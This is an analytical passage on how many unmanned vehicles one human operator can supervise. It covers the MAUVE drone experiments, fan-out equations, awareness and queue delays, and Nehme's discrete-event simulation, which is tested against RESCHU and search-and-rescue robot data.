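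Observers saw operators repeat a request until the last possible moment instead of giving up one target to protect later ones. Mitchell and colleagues think that these operators overestimated small chances of approval, and that the highlighting led them to try to perfect the whole schedule when a drone needed immediate help. The 2006 paper adds that the display did not distinguish likely conflicts in the next five minutes from much less certain ones 10 or 15 minutes away. Under pressure, operators treated them all as equally likely.

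People using the manual table could not easily see conflicts between drones, so they worked on whatever was due next. The table showed clock times, which they had to compare with the clock on the map screen, so they kept looking at both screens. People using the timelines often looked at little else. Some of them flew drones straight through threat areas visible on the map, or tried to fire at a target while the drone was circling a different one.

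In the active group's busy sessions, most of the queue delay came from a few long queues near the end, when several difficult replanning problems arrived close together. A session average does not show this late buildup. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) later adapted the fan-out work into a dynamic model for predicting workload during supervision.

The explanation is plausible because it fits both the request counts and what the observers saw, but it only describes how three people behaved with one display. Mitchell and colleagues thought the result for the active version was more likely than the others to be specific to its design.

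Wait times also don't reflect some failures, such as when the computer fires on schedule at a target that headquarters has just cancelled. The super-active group had the least waiting and the highest scores, but it destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups did. The numbers were too small for this difference to be significant.

### Does inactivity mean lost awareness?

The 2008 paper describes awareness delay as time when a drone had a problem and the operator was neither dealing with it nor doing any other task. The 2005 rule was broader and counted every wait that was not interaction delay or queue delay as awareness delay. Suppose drone C needs help while the operator is working on drone B, and the operator then turns to drone D. Under the 2005 rule, C's wait counts as awareness delay even if the operator knew C needed help and judged D more urgent.

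Cummings and Mitchell describe such a choice. Two operators became overloaded in the busy session. One concentrated on some of the drones and left another circling for more than seven minutes, missing three targets. The other tried to manage all four, left a drone circling for nearly five minutes, sent one through a threat area and missed six targets. Ignoring a drone was the better strategy, but under the rule, much of the resulting wait would count as lost awareness.

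Waiting can also be sensible when a vehicle may recover by itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), experienced supervisors gave an exploring robot more time before they stepped in. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Clicks alone would not distinguish this kind of deliberate wait from a failure to notice the problem.

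The team also tried to measure awareness directly. The simulated commander asked 12 questions per session, such as how many targets were due in the next five minutes, and the team graded the answers. The grades did not agree with a rating scale based on experts' observations of each session, and the team dropped the questions and kept the ratings. But one of the four items in the ratings was the time drones spent waiting at targets because of lost awareness, so the ratings cannot independently confirm the awareness delays.

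The published accounts also differ on which measure produced the results. The 2005 report gives a set of significance values for the ratings, and the 2006 paper gives the same values for the questions.

The strong correlation between awareness delay and poor performance has a similar weakness. A missed target lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting, so delay and performance would be related even if the operator's state of mind played no part.

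The observers saw real lapses, such as operators forgetting to fire or losing track of where a drone was. Much of the 263.7-second awareness delay was probably lost awareness, but the figure also seems to include triage, patience and penalties for missed targets. The cause matters most when choosing a remedy, because a better alarm helps only operators who have not noticed a drone, and those who have noticed it but have no time need a smaller workload.

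### Solving the revised equation

Cummings and Mitchell put the delays from the busy session into the revised equation. The predicted capacity was 36% lower than the original equation's with the super-active display, and up to 67% lower with the others. For the drone that runs for 300 seconds and needs 60 seconds of attention, a 36% drop would reduce fan-out from 6 to 3.8, equivalent to about 46 seconds of waiting per request. A 67% drop would reduce it to 2, equivalent to about four minutes of waiting.

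These percentages are calculated and do not come from observing how many drones people could handle. Adding any wait to the denominator lowers the result, so the experiment could only show the size of the reduction. Every operator had four drones, so the experiment did not test whether they would do better with three or much worse with five.

The fixed number of drones also causes a deeper problem. An analyst needs the fleet size to find the queue delay, and the queue delay to calculate the fleet size. The analyst can guess a number of drones, calculate the delay for that number, and check whether the equation returns the guess. The table shows this calculation for the same 300-second and 60-second drone, using queue delays from the finite-source queue. The last two columns assume that each request also goes unnoticed for an average of 60 seconds. Queue delays are a little shorter in those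 columns because a drone isn't in line until the operator notices it.

| Drones assumed | Queue delay, all requests noticed at once | Resulting fan-out | Queue delay, 60 s unnoticed | Resulting fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 s | 5.3 | 9 s | 3.3 |
| 3 | 23 s | 4.6 | 19 s | 3.2 |
| 4 | 39 s | 4.0 | 32 s | 3.0 |
| 5 | 60 s | 3.5 | 49 s | 2.8 |
| 6 | 85 s | 3.1 | 70 s | 2.6 |

With queue delay alone, the assumed and calculated numbers of drones agree at about four. Adding a minute of awareness delay lowers that number to about three. An analyst who measured queue delay with six drones and used the equation only once would conclude that an operator can handle three. Measuring it with two drones instead would give an answer of five.

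MAUVE's delays all come from fleets of four. Queue delay grows with fleet size, so the equation's fleet-size estimate is too low if it is below four and too high if it is above four. This error was probably modest in MAUVE, because queue delay made up only about 9% of the waiting.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) measured how long automated vehicles were neglected at road works while remote operators helped them, handling between one and four requests at once. Neglected time was lowest with one request and highest with four, when the differences between operators were also largest. It was lower overall with the path planning interface than with the Trajectory interface, which became especially demanding as soon as there was more than one vehicle.

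Even a consistent solution needs interpretation. Write D for the whole denominator, the time a drone is out of action in each cycle. Then

fan-out = neglect time / D + 1 = (neglect time + D) / D

The right-hand side of the revised equation is one divided by the share of time each drone spends out of action. So when the assumed and calculated fleet sizes agree, the number of drones multiplied by that share is one, meaning that one drone is out of action on average. With four drones and no awareness delay, each drone is out of action for 99 of every 399 seconds, or about a quarter of the time.

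In the original equation, one drone is always being served. When drones also wait for the operator, that drone may be in line instead, and in the finite-source queue an operator with four drones is still free about 40% of the time. The revised equation therefore does not show that four is the most an operator should handle.

Cummings and Mitchell say they intended the revised equation only to set an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not to predict the exact number. The limit is lower than the original, but it does not apply to operators in general, because the awareness delays that lower it came from people with about two hours of training. Mitchell and colleagues expected that much more training could change the results considerably, especially awareness delay, although they thought it would remain the largest part of the waiting.

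The experiment varied the schedule display but not the number of drones or their automation, so the data do not fully support the conclusion that there is a ceiling on the number of vehicles however autonomous they become.

The table keeps awareness delay at 60 seconds for every fleet size, but in MAUVE the delay was longer in the busy session than in the quiet one, so it probably grows with the number of drones as well. If each extra drone makes the operator slower to notice the others, the operator's workload, the queue and the awareness delay depend on one another and have to be calculated together.

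## How a discrete-event simulation of an operator works

A computer can calculate workload, queue and awareness delay together by simulating a mission one request at a time. White and Ingalls (2009), in *Introduction to Simulation*, define simulation as experimentation with a model. A discrete-event simulation treats the time between events as empty and skips it. If a drone requests help at 100 seconds and the next event is another request at 130 seconds, the clock jumps from 100 to 130.

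Carbonell had used queueing simulation for pilots and Schmidt for air traffic controllers. Nehme extended it to one operator with a mixed team of vehicles. The model also appears in *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues, 2008). Mekdeci and Cummings (2009) later simulated several operators working as a team, in *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control*.

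### Where requests come from

Nehme sorts requests into three categories:

- Vehicle-generated events are an expected part of the mission, such as a drone that reaches its target and sends back an image for the operator to identify.
- Operator-induced events occur when the operator steps in although the vehicle has not asked for anything, for example to redraw a route so that a drone arrives sooner.
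- Environmental events come from outside, such as a storm or a new threat area that crosses a planned route.

The vehicle-generated events represent the level of automation. If new software lets drones choose their next targets, the modeler deletes the request for a target from the simulation. The operator-induced events represent the operator's management style. Nehme and Cummings contrast operators who leave the automation alone until it needs them with operators who constantly interfere. Interfering raises an operator's utilization with the same vehicles, and the modeler reproduces this by making operator-induced events more frequent.

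### When requests arrive

Environmental events, such as storms, arrive whether or not the operator has dealt with the previous one. The program repeatedly draws a random time gap and schedules the next event at the end of it. Requests arrive the same way in the open queue described earlier, except that here the gaps can follow any distribution.

The timing of a vehicle's requests usually depends on the operator, because a waiting drone sends no new requests of the same kind. Nehme models this as a closed loop with two servers and a single request, such as an image to identify. One server is the operator, and the other is an imaginary server that represents the vehicle working alone. When the operator finishes with the image, the request moves to the imaginary server for a random time, which represents the flight to the next target, and then rejoins the operator's queue. Because the loop holds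 only one request, a second image cannot arrive while the first is waiting.

If every drone has one such loop, all drones are identical and service times are exponential, the result is the finite-source queue. The time at the imaginary server is a neglect time for one type of request, not for the whole vehicle, so a drone with one loop for images and another for fuel warnings can send a fuel warning while its image is still in line.

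Some requests arise only after the operator finishes another. For example, a drone may need a new destination once the operator has identified its target. The model blocks the destination request until the identification ends. The follow-up request does not always happen, so the modeler can assign it a probability, and can also add a delay before it reaches the operator.

The simulation needs a separate stream of random times for each loop and each type of environmental event. For three drones with two types of request each, two submarines with three types each, and one kind of storm, it needs 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 = 13 streams.

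Nehme took the times for these streams from logs of RESCHU, an online simulation in which one person supervised five vehicles that searched for objects. One team had three aircraft and two underwater vehicles. After the operator finished a search, an aircraft took an average of 108 seconds to reach the next target and request another search. Half of the searches took less than 19 seconds, but the average was about 24 because a few took much longer. The standard deviation of the search times was 0.7 times the mean, compared with 0.4 for scripted radio calls and 1 for exponentially distributed times.

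Fitted distributions need checking before they go into a program. For a different team, Nehme fitted a normal distribution, with a mean of 3.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 7.3, to the time that operators took to change a vehicle's destination. A third of the values drawn from it are negative. A program has to either draw those values again, which raises the average to 7.2 seconds, or replace them with zero, which raises it to 4.8. The error matters little here because the task is so short, but in a long task it would distort every wait.

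In the model, every request joins the line and none leaves it early. Nehme excluded the alternatives because they would require the request itself to make a decision. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), by contrast, each robot decides whether to interrupt the operator or to try to get out of trouble alone and risk failing.

### Serving a request

To find how long a request occupies the operator, the program draws two times separately and adds them. The first is the time spent dealing with the request, and the second is interaction delay, which covers deciding what to do, recalling what the vehicle was doing, and waiting for the system to supply information. If the first time already includes thinking time, including it in the second would count it twice.

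Interaction delay is hard to extract from a log. When a RESCHU vehicle finished a task, the software gave it a new destination, which the operator could change. The operator might spend the time before the change thinking about it or doing something else, so Nehme estimated the delay only from cases in which the operator did nothing else between the assignment and the change.

The outcome of a service can change when the vehicle's later requests arrive. If a vehicle is damaged because the operator was slow to route it around a threat, it flies more slowly for the rest of the mission, so all its later requests come further apart. Other changes affect only the next request. In the mixed RESCHU team, sending an aircraft to a different target cut the average time to its next search from 108 seconds to 63, so an operator who improves the routes gets the next task sooner.

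The switching strategy determines which request the operator handles next. Under first come, first served, the operator takes requests in the order they joined the line. Under a priority rule, an urgent request goes to the front but does not interrupt the service in progress. The modeler can also program mixtures of the two that real operators have used, but every simulated operator then follows the same rule throughout.

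### The algorithm

The program keeps a list of future events in order of time. Nehme's pseudocode amounts to these steps:

1. Set the clock to zero. For each stream, draw the time of the first request and put it on the list. Leave out requests that another request has to trigger.
2. Take the earliest event off the list and move the clock to its time. If the mission is over, stop.
3. If the event is a new request and the operator is free, start the service and put its end on the list. If the operator is busy, add the request to the line.
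4. If the new request came from an independent stream, draw the time of the next one and put it on the list.
5. If the event is the end of a service, apply its effects. These include changes to the vehicle, points scored, and the time of the next request in the same loop.
6. If other requests are in line after a service ends, pick one by the switching strategy, start it, and put its end on the list.
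7. Go back to step 2.

### A trace by hand

Suppose four drones need help, and the operator serves them first come, first served. Drone A needs help at 100 seconds and takes 60 seconds to serve. B needs help at 130 seconds and takes 20, C needs it at 140 and takes 40, and D needs it at 260 and takes 30.

| Clock | Event | Operator | In line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | A needs help | starts A | nobody |
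| 130 s | B needs help | busy with A | B |
| 140 s | C needs help | busy with A | B, C |
| 160 s | A is finished | starts B | C |
| 180 s | B is finished | starts C | nobody |
| 220 s | C is finished | free | nobody |
| 260 s | D needs help | starts D | nobody |
| 290 s | D is finished | free | nobody |

Eight events cover the 290 seconds. B waits 30 seconds and C waits 40, while A and D do not wait. The operator is busy for 150 seconds, so utilization is 52%. At 160 seconds the program also draws how long A will run alone. If it draws 300 seconds, it schedules A's next request for 460 seconds.

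A priority rule would change only the step at 160 seconds. If C were more urgent than B, the operator would serve C first, so C would wait 20 seconds and B would wait 70.

### The awareness penalty

So far, the operator knows about every request as soon as it arises. To include lapses, Nehme adds an awareness delay that depends on how busy the operator has been. The curve of delay against utilization is U-shaped: an overloaded operator has no time to look around, and an operator with too little to do stops paying attention. Four parameters set its shape:

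- the smallest delay, which applies when utilization is at its best level
- the centre, which is the utilization at which the delay is smallest
- the width of the range around the centre over which the delay stays at its smallest value
- the scale, which sets how steeply the delay grows outside that range, and which equals the delay at 0% and 100% if the curve is symmetrical

For a curve centred on 50%, a parabola that meets these conditions is

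delay = smallest + (scale − smallest) × (d / D)²

where d is the distance from the current utilization to the edge of the flat range, and D is the largest value that d can take. Suppose the smallest delay is zero, the flat range runs from 30% to 70%, and the scale is 60 seconds. D is then 30 percentage points. At 80% utilization the delay is 60 × (10/30)², or about 7 seconds. It is 27 seconds at 90% and 60 seconds at 100%. At 10% it is again 27 seconds.

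Nehme tried a model with no penalty, one with a plain parabola, and one with a curve that was flat from 30% to 70% utilization and had nine times the parabola's scale. In *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) later used a relation measured in an experiment instead of an assumed curve. The same limits appear on the results page of SHADO, a later online simulator, in the advice that operators underperform if they spend too much of a shift below 30% utilization or above 70%.

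The U shape comes from the Yerkes–Dodson law. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson related the strength of a stimulus to how quickly mice learned a habit. In 1955 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed a similar relationship for people, in which performance peaks at a medium level of arousal. Nehme treats utilization as a measure of arousal. Other research had used performance to measure situation awareness, so Nehme reasons that if utilization affects performance, it must also be related to awareness.

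This argument makes the curve plausible but does not establish it. An overloaded operator may know that six drones are waiting and still perform badly, because there is time to serve only one. The simulation already counts that loss as queue delay, so a modeler who sets the scale of the curve from the drop in performance counts it twice, the second time as inattention.

The result also depends on the time window used to measure recent utilization. Nehme lets the modeler choose its length, up to the whole mission so far. If an operator has nothing to do for ten minutes and then works without a break for two, utilization over the whole twelve minutes is 17%, and the example curve gives a delay of 11 seconds, as if the operator were bored. Utilization over the last two minutes is 100%, which gives a delay of 60 seconds.

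*Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* offers a smoother alternative to a fixed window. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) describes a system that prescribes rest when utilization passes a threshold, for a time of

rest = τ × ln(current utilization / best utilization)

If utilization decays exponentially during rest, the time an operator needs to reach the best utilization level depends on the starting level and the time constant τ. With τ at 300 seconds, an operator at 90% utilization needs about two minutes of rest to fall to 60%. Under this model, past work gradually counts for less in the calculation.

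In Nehme's model, the program adds the penalty to the time that the request spends at the imaginary server:

time before the request reaches the operator = time the vehicle works alone + awareness delay

The model thus treats an unnoticed drone like one that is still flying normally, so it does not yet hold a place in the queue. The penalty applies only to requests that depend on earlier ones. Environmental events enter the queue as soon as they occur, although an operator could also overlook a new threat area. The curve also gives a single delay for each level of utilization, so two operators who have been equally busy always overlook a request for the same length of time.

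### Two unnoticed requests

To see the effect of the penalty, suppose that C and D in the trace each go unnoticed for 25 seconds. C now joins the line at 165 seconds, when the operator is busy with B, and D joins at 285, when the operator is free.

| Drone | Needs help | Wait if noticed at once | Joins the line after the lapse | Service starts | Awareness delay | Queue delay | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
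| A | 100 s | 0 s | 100 s | 100 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| B | 130 s | 30 s | 130 s | 160 s | 0 s | 30 s | 30 s |
| C | 140 s | 40 s | 165 s | 180 s | 25 s | 15 s | 40 s |
| D | 260 s | 0 s | 285 s | 285 s | 25 s | 0 s | 25 s |

The first lapse does not delay C because the operator could not have started on it before 180 seconds anyway. The second delays D by the full 25 seconds because the operator was free. The two lapses total 50 seconds but add only 25 seconds of waiting.

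Unless another drone overtakes it, a drone waits for the time it goes unnoticed or the time the operator needs to clear the work ahead of it, whichever is longer. If C had gone unnoticed for 50 seconds, it would have waited 50 seconds instead of 40. Suppose that at 150 seconds a fifth drone, E, needs 30 seconds of service, and the operator notices it immediately. E joins the line before C does, so C waits 70 seconds instead of 40, and E waits 30 seconds instead of the 70 it would have waited behind C.

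The split between causes therefore depends partly on the rule used to classify delays. The simulation assigns 25 seconds of C's wait to awareness and 15 to the queue. The rule that Mitchell and colleagues used for the MAUVE logs would count all 40 seconds as queue delay, because the operator was busy with other drones and turned to C promptly afterwards. Total waits from a simulation and an experiment can be compared directly, but the share due to each cause can be compared only if both follow the same rule.

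The same overlap occurs in long-run averages. For eight drones that each run for 300 seconds and need 60 seconds of service, the finite-source formulas give a utilization of 93% and a mean queue delay of 156 seconds. The example curve, with utilization measured over a long period, adds an awareness delay. Requests from unnoticed drones reach the operator later, so utilization falls, which in turn shortens the awareness delay. The values settle at a utilization of 91%, an awareness delay of 28 seconds and a queue delay of 141 seconds. A drone now waits about 169 seconds, so the awareness delay lengthens the wait by only 13 seconds.

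At low utilization, the loop runs in the opposite direction. An operator with too little to do notices requests more slowly, so they receive fewer requests and have even less to do. With two drones that each run for ten minutes, this lowers utilization only from 18.0% to 17.8%. The effect would matter more at a larger scale.

### Outputs

Each run gives the operator's utilization and the time each request spent waiting. The average wait can be calculated per vehicle or per time a vehicle joins a queue, and *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), which models remotely driven trucks, reports both. A truck that waits one minute on each of ten occasions has a wait of ten minutes by the first measure and one minute by the second.

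One run reflects only one set of random draws, so Nehme ran the model 5,000 times for each RESCHU team and 10,000 times for each configuration in another data set. If the average wait varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 25 seconds, the mean of 5,000 runs has a standard error of about a third of a second. This standard error measures only the precision of the calculation, not whether the curve, the distributions or the switching strategy are right.

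### Mixed vehicles, changing conditions and mission scores

A simulation of a mixed team only needs different distributions for different vehicles. For identical drones with exponential times, the finite-source formulas need only the number of drones waiting. If the drones differ and the operator serves them in order of arrival, the formulas also have to include which drones are waiting and in what order, because a long service near the front of the line delays every drone behind it. Four different drones have 65 possible states instead of five, and eight have 109,601 instead of nine. Realistic service times multiply the number further, because the time already spent on the current request then matters too. Nehme and Cummings call the problem mathematically intractable.

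The formulas also describe averages over a long period in which conditions stay the same. If four drones each run for 300 seconds between requests and need 60 seconds of service, the operator receives a request about every 100 seconds, or about six in a ten-minute session. That is too few for the averages to settle, especially if all four drones start in good order. A simulation can start with every drone running, end after ten minutes, and include changes along the way, such as damage to a drone halfway through or more frequent threats towards the end.

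Mission scores are difficult to derive from an average wait. In MAUVE, the operator had 30 seconds to arm and fire, and lost the target if the wait was longer. Two fleets with the same average wait can therefore destroy very different numbers of targets. A simulation awards points as each service ends, and the modeler can reduce the points for late services.

The program can also count completed tasks, but the scoring rule has to match the mission. Nehme simulated a rescue game in which robots removed objects from a maze. When operators had no decision support, each object took two requests, one to assign the robot a destination and one to identify the object, so the model scored one point per two requests served. When the software chose the destinations, the model scored one point per request.

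### Replaying recorded behaviour

A simulation does not have to contain a queue or an awareness curve. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, replay pieces of recorded missions instead. Their log shows, at each time step, which vehicle the operator was serving and what state every vehicle was in. They cut it into four sets of samples:

- how a vehicle's state changed while the operator served it
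- how its state changed after the operator left it
- how long the operator took to turn to the next vehicle
- what state that vehicle was in when the operator chose it

To simulate a mission, the program draws a switching time and advances every vehicle by that much time. It then draws the vehicle that the operator chooses, plays a recorded interaction with that vehicle while the others continue, and gives it a new recorded sequence for its time alone. Then the program repeats the cycle.

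The program is more likely to draw samples recorded at moments similar to the simulated one. For a vehicle's behaviour, it draws only from recorded vehicles in the same state and gives more weight to samples from a similar time in the mission. For the operator's behaviour, it compares whole teams of vehicles. It pairs the recorded vehicles with the simulated ones as closely as possible and multiplies the similarities of the pairs, so one badly matched vehicle makes a sample unlikely to be drawn.

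Each recording of a vehicle working alone stops when the operator comes back, so it doesn't show what the vehicle would have done next. Crandall and colleagues suggest filling this gap by simulating the vehicle, whose position and programming are known, or by using the rest of another recording in which a vehicle passed through the same states.

This method needs no theory about why operators respond late, since any lapses are already in the recorded switching times. But those times combine pauses with different causes. During a 20-second pause, the operator may have been choosing between two drones, watching a fleet that needed nothing, or overlooking a request. Crandall and colleagues note that separating these would require knowing what the operator intended. Their simulation can therefore reproduce slow responses, but it cannot predict how much a better alarm would shorten them. In Nehme's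 model, a designer can test the alarm by lowering the awareness curve, though the accuracy of the prediction depends on the accuracy of the curve.

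## Tests of the simulations against human operators

Researchers test these simulations by replication and by prediction. In replication, they fit the inputs to data from an experiment and check whether the simulation reproduces that experiment's wait times and scores. In prediction, they fit the simulation to one condition and forecast another that they kept out of the fit, such as a different team of vehicles. Designers need predictions because they want to know about systems that nobody has built yet. Crandall and colleagues state that reproducing their own data does not show any predictive ability.

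Most of the evidence comes from two simulated missions, RESCHU and a search-and-rescue game with ground robots.

### The RESCHU experiment

In RESCHU, the operator looked for objects such as cars and swimming pools. A vehicle travelled to an area of interest by itself, and an alert flashed when it arrived. The operator then panned and zoomed the vehicle's camera to find the object, and marked it. The software chose the next area, sometimes poorly, and the operator could pick a better one. The operator also had to route vehicles around threat areas, which changed during the mission.

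Nehme gave each participant one of three teams of five vehicles.

| Team | Vehicles | Participants | Mean search time | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | five medium-altitude aircraft | 26 | 24.3 s | highest of the three |
| Middle | three medium-altitude aircraft, two underwater vehicles | 25 | 24.4 s | 63.9% |
| Most mixed | two medium-altitude aircraft, two underwater vehicles, one high-altitude aircraft | 23 | 27.6 s | 53.7% |

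The underwater vehicles were slow, so they needed the operator less often. The high-altitude aircraft needed only a click on arrival, which revealed what the other vehicles should look for in that area. More mixed teams gave the operator less work, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the mix from that of the workload.

The 74 participants were between 18 and 50 years old, and 68 of them were men. Ten had worked with unmanned vehicles before. They took part online, practised for as long as they liked (about ten minutes on average), and then supervised their team for ten minutes. Nehme recorded the share of possible targets each person identified correctly, the average time a vehicle waited for its search to begin, and the operator's utilization.

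Utilization here counted only the time the operator spent interacting with the display. It left out monitoring, so someone who clicked for 60% of the session and studied the map for the rest had a utilization of 60% without ever being idle. It also left out time spent thinking about a new destination. Cummings and Mitchell count such mental work as busy time, so their 70% limit does not apply directly to these figures.

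### Replication

Nehme fitted separate distributions to each team's data and ran the simulation with them. For all three teams, the simulated wait, utilization and score fell within the 95% confidence intervals around the operators' averages. The simulation also reproduced the main differences between teams. Vehicles in the uniform team waited longer than those in the most mixed team, and the uniform team's operators scored lower than the middle team's.

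Some of this agreement follows from the inputs. Utilization is roughly the number of services multiplied by their average length, and both came from the logs that the simulation was supposed to match. Wait times are a better test because the simulation generates them from how requests overlap.

Checking whether a simulation's prediction falls within the confidence interval around the human average is a lenient test when there are few participants. With 25 people, a 95% interval extends about 0.4 standard deviations to either side of the average, so a prediction can be off by that much and still pass. With fewer people, the interval is wider and a less accurate simulation can pass.

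The simulation reproduced the differences between individual operators less well. Its spread in utilization closely matched theirs, but its wait times and scores varied too little. Nehme attributes the low variation to its single switching strategy and its fixed awareness delay at each level of utilization, since real operators probably vary in both.

The match in utilization supports this explanation. Serving the same requests in a different order changes who waits and for how long but barely changes the total work. If the problem had been that some operators were consistently slower than others, the simulated spread of utilization would also have been too small.

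Simulated wait times vary too little between sessions, so the simulation produces too few sessions with very long waits. This makes a design look safer than it is for a mission with deadlines. Nehme suggests drawing both the operator's strategy and the awareness delay at random, but notes that it is often unclear which strategy an operator is following.

### Predicting a different team

Nehme then used the simulation of the middle team to forecast the results of the other two. For the uniform team, this meant replacing the two underwater vehicles with two more medium-altitude aircraft, whose timings were already in the middle team's data. All three results fell within the confidence intervals. The simulation had not used data from the people whose results it forecast. But operators of the middle and uniform teams took almost exactly the same time to search, so the simulation did not have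 to predict any change in how people searched.

The most mixed team included a type of aircraft that the middle team lacked, so Nehme estimated how often it would need the operator by placing areas of interest at random on the map and calculating the distances between them. The forecast of the average wait was accurate, but the simulated operators were less busy than the real ones and identified more targets.

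Two mistakes caused these results. Real operators of the most mixed team took 27.6 seconds per search, but the simulation used the middle team's 24.4 seconds. The real operators may have taken longer because they had more time, although Nehme points out that only a controlled experiment could establish this. The simulated operators finished each search sooner, so they were less busy and completed more searches. On its own, this mistake would also have made the simulated waits too short.

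The other mistake was in the switching strategy. With the middle team, seven areas were available for redirecting vehicles, and the simulation let operators redirect a vehicle before starting a waiting search. With the most mixed team, only five such areas were available, and many operators did the searches first. The simulation kept the old strategy, so searches waited behind redirections that real operators would have postponed. This lengthened the simulated waits enough to roughly cancel the effect of the short searches.

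Two mistakes in the simulation cancelled out, so a designer who checked only the wait times would have concluded that the simulation was right. Both mistakes came from assuming that people keep their habits when their vehicles change. In another team, the mistakes might have added up.

### Errors in the inputs

To find out which inputs matter most, Nehme increased the average search time by 5, 10, 15 and 20%, and separately did the same with the average time between a vehicle's searches. These changes affected wait time more than they affected utilization or the score, and errors in the search time mattered more than errors in the time between searches.

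The finite-source queue shows why. In the earlier example with four drones, increasing the service time from 60 seconds to 68, about the same proportional difference as between 24.4 and 27.6, raises the mean wait from 39 seconds to 50. Increasing the neglect time by the same proportion, from 300 seconds to 340, lowers the wait only to 34 seconds. The average number of drones ahead of a new request depends only on the ratio of service time to neglect time. Both errors change that ratio, but a longer service time also makes each drone ahead take longer.

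Nehme takes the accurate waits in the replication as evidence that the fitted search times were accurate. This inference is unsafe because the forecast for the most mixed team produced an accurate wait from a search time that was 12% too short. The sensitivity test varied only the timing of searches, not the switching strategy, although a wrong strategy was one of the two errors in that forecast.

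Nehme also tested the simulation at an extreme by adding identical vehicles. Utilization approached 100%, as it should, at about nine vehicles, provided that the calculation included the time spent deciding on new destinations. No participant supervised more than five vehicles, so this was a check of the simulation's logic, and Nehme warns against treating nine as a general limit.

### Search and rescue with two to eight robots

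In the search-and-rescue game, the operator sent ground robots into a building to bring out objects. The operator gave a robot a destination on the map, and the robot found its own way there. Before a robot could pick up an object, the operator had to find a US city on a second map, a task that stood in for identifying the object in a camera image. After eight minutes the building blew up, destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

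Nehme applied the queueing simulation to data that earlier research had collected from this game for other purposes. Each operator had supervised two, four, six and eight robots. Some operators had no decision support, and others had robots that could choose their own destinations. Of the 16 simulated averages, 11 were within the 95% confidence intervals.

| Result compared | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
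|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects collected, no decision support | 1.6 standard deviations too low | within | within | 0.6 too high |
| Objects collected, full decision support | within | within | within | within |
| Utilization, no decision support | 2 too low | 0.8 off | within | within |
| Utilization, full decision support | about 1 too low | within | within | within |

This test is another replication, because the timings used in the simulation came from the same game sessions as the test data. Nehme calls it external validation on the grounds that the data are independent of the work on the simulation.

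The simulation was least accurate with two robots, where its operators had too little to do. Nehme suspects that the awareness curve penalised low utilization too heavily, and adds that real operators made extra work for themselves. The extra work must explain at least part of the error, because a version of the simulation with no awareness penalty also scored too low with two robots. In their own study of the game, Crandall and Cummings saw operators with few robots micromanage them, changing their destinations and routes whenever the robots seemed to behave oddly.

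Crandall and Cummings also tested how well a simulation fitted to one team size could forecast results for others. Twelve people played the game with all four team sizes. For each size, the researchers built a replay simulation from the recordings and used it to forecast the results for every size, with 10,000 runs per forecast. The simulations were reasonably accurate for the size they were built from. Their forecasts got worse as the team size moved further from that one, especially when the recordings came from teams of two. The forecasts also tended to be slightly pessimistic, predicting too few objects collected and too many robots lost.

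The time an operator spent on each interaction differed by only 2.3 seconds between teams of two and eight robots. But robots in larger teams went much longer without attention, because operators had less time to micromanage and sent robots to objects deeper in the building, which took longer to reach. Operators of larger teams were also less likely to choose the right robot to help, judged against the best choices a simulation could find. Data recorded with two robots therefore give the wrong neglect times and choices for a team of eight. Crandall and Cummings suggest fitting a simulation to several team sizes at once, which would show how these habits change but would need a larger experiment.

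The same data give a rare test of the fan-out equations against people. Operators did best with four to six robots, since larger teams collected hardly any more objects and lost more robots. The original equation's estimate rose almost linearly with the size of the team used for the measurements, because neglect time rose too. The estimate fell between four and six only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight robots. The revised equation, which includes wait times, gave much the same estimate for every team size measured, but that estimate was below the best team size, so in this game the equation failed even as an upper limit.

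### Forecasting an aid for the operator

Crandall and colleagues tested the replay method in a larger study of 64 people, split into four groups. One group had no aids. Another had software that suggested two possible cities on the map and was right 70 to 75% of the time. In the third group, robots chose their own destinations unless the operator overruled them within 15 seconds. The fourth group had both aids. Everyone practised for three sessions, by which point performance had levelled off, and then played with all four team sizes.

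The researchers fitted one simulation per team size to data from the group without aids, tuning three constants to minimise the error. Over 5,000 runs, the simulations collected nearly the same number of objects as the human operators. They lost slightly more robots than the operators did in teams of six and eight, but the losses were within the 95% confidence intervals. Getting every robot out in time requires precisely timed choices, and with larger teams, fewer recorded moments resemble any given moment in the simulation.

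Crandall and colleagues forecast the effect of the city suggestions by editing the recordings. For example, if a recorded interaction contained 11 time steps of looking for a city, and operators with the aid would need about six, the edited version would replace the 11 steps with six and leave the rest unchanged. The new search times came from a separate trial of the aid, so this was a real forecast. They report that their models could predict how changes to the interface and to the robots' autonomy altered performance.

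It is hard to tell from the game data how demanding this test was. Only the group with both aids collected significantly more objects than the group with neither, so the data could not rule out a forecast of no improvement for either aid alone. The forecast for the city suggestions also assumes that an aid changes only how long a task takes, but operators in RESCHU changed their strategy when the vehicles changed. An operator who finds cities faster might use the time saved to micromanage.

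### Does attention follow the assumed curve?

Nehme compared the three versions of the awareness curve on the search-and-rescue data. Without any penalty, the simulation predicted too many objects and too much utilization for teams of four, six and eight. The plain parabola improved the predictions slightly, and the scaled curve with the flat middle gave the most accurate ones.

The last curve's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nehme chose the size of its penalty to minimise the error on the same data. Since a penalty of zero is the same as no curve, the best penalty can never fit worse than no curve, even if the theory behind it is wrong. The small improvement from the plain parabola is more informative, because nobody had tuned its size. But the untuned simulation worked too fast for three of the four team sizes, so anything that slowed it down, such as time lost switching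 between robots, might also have improved the fit.

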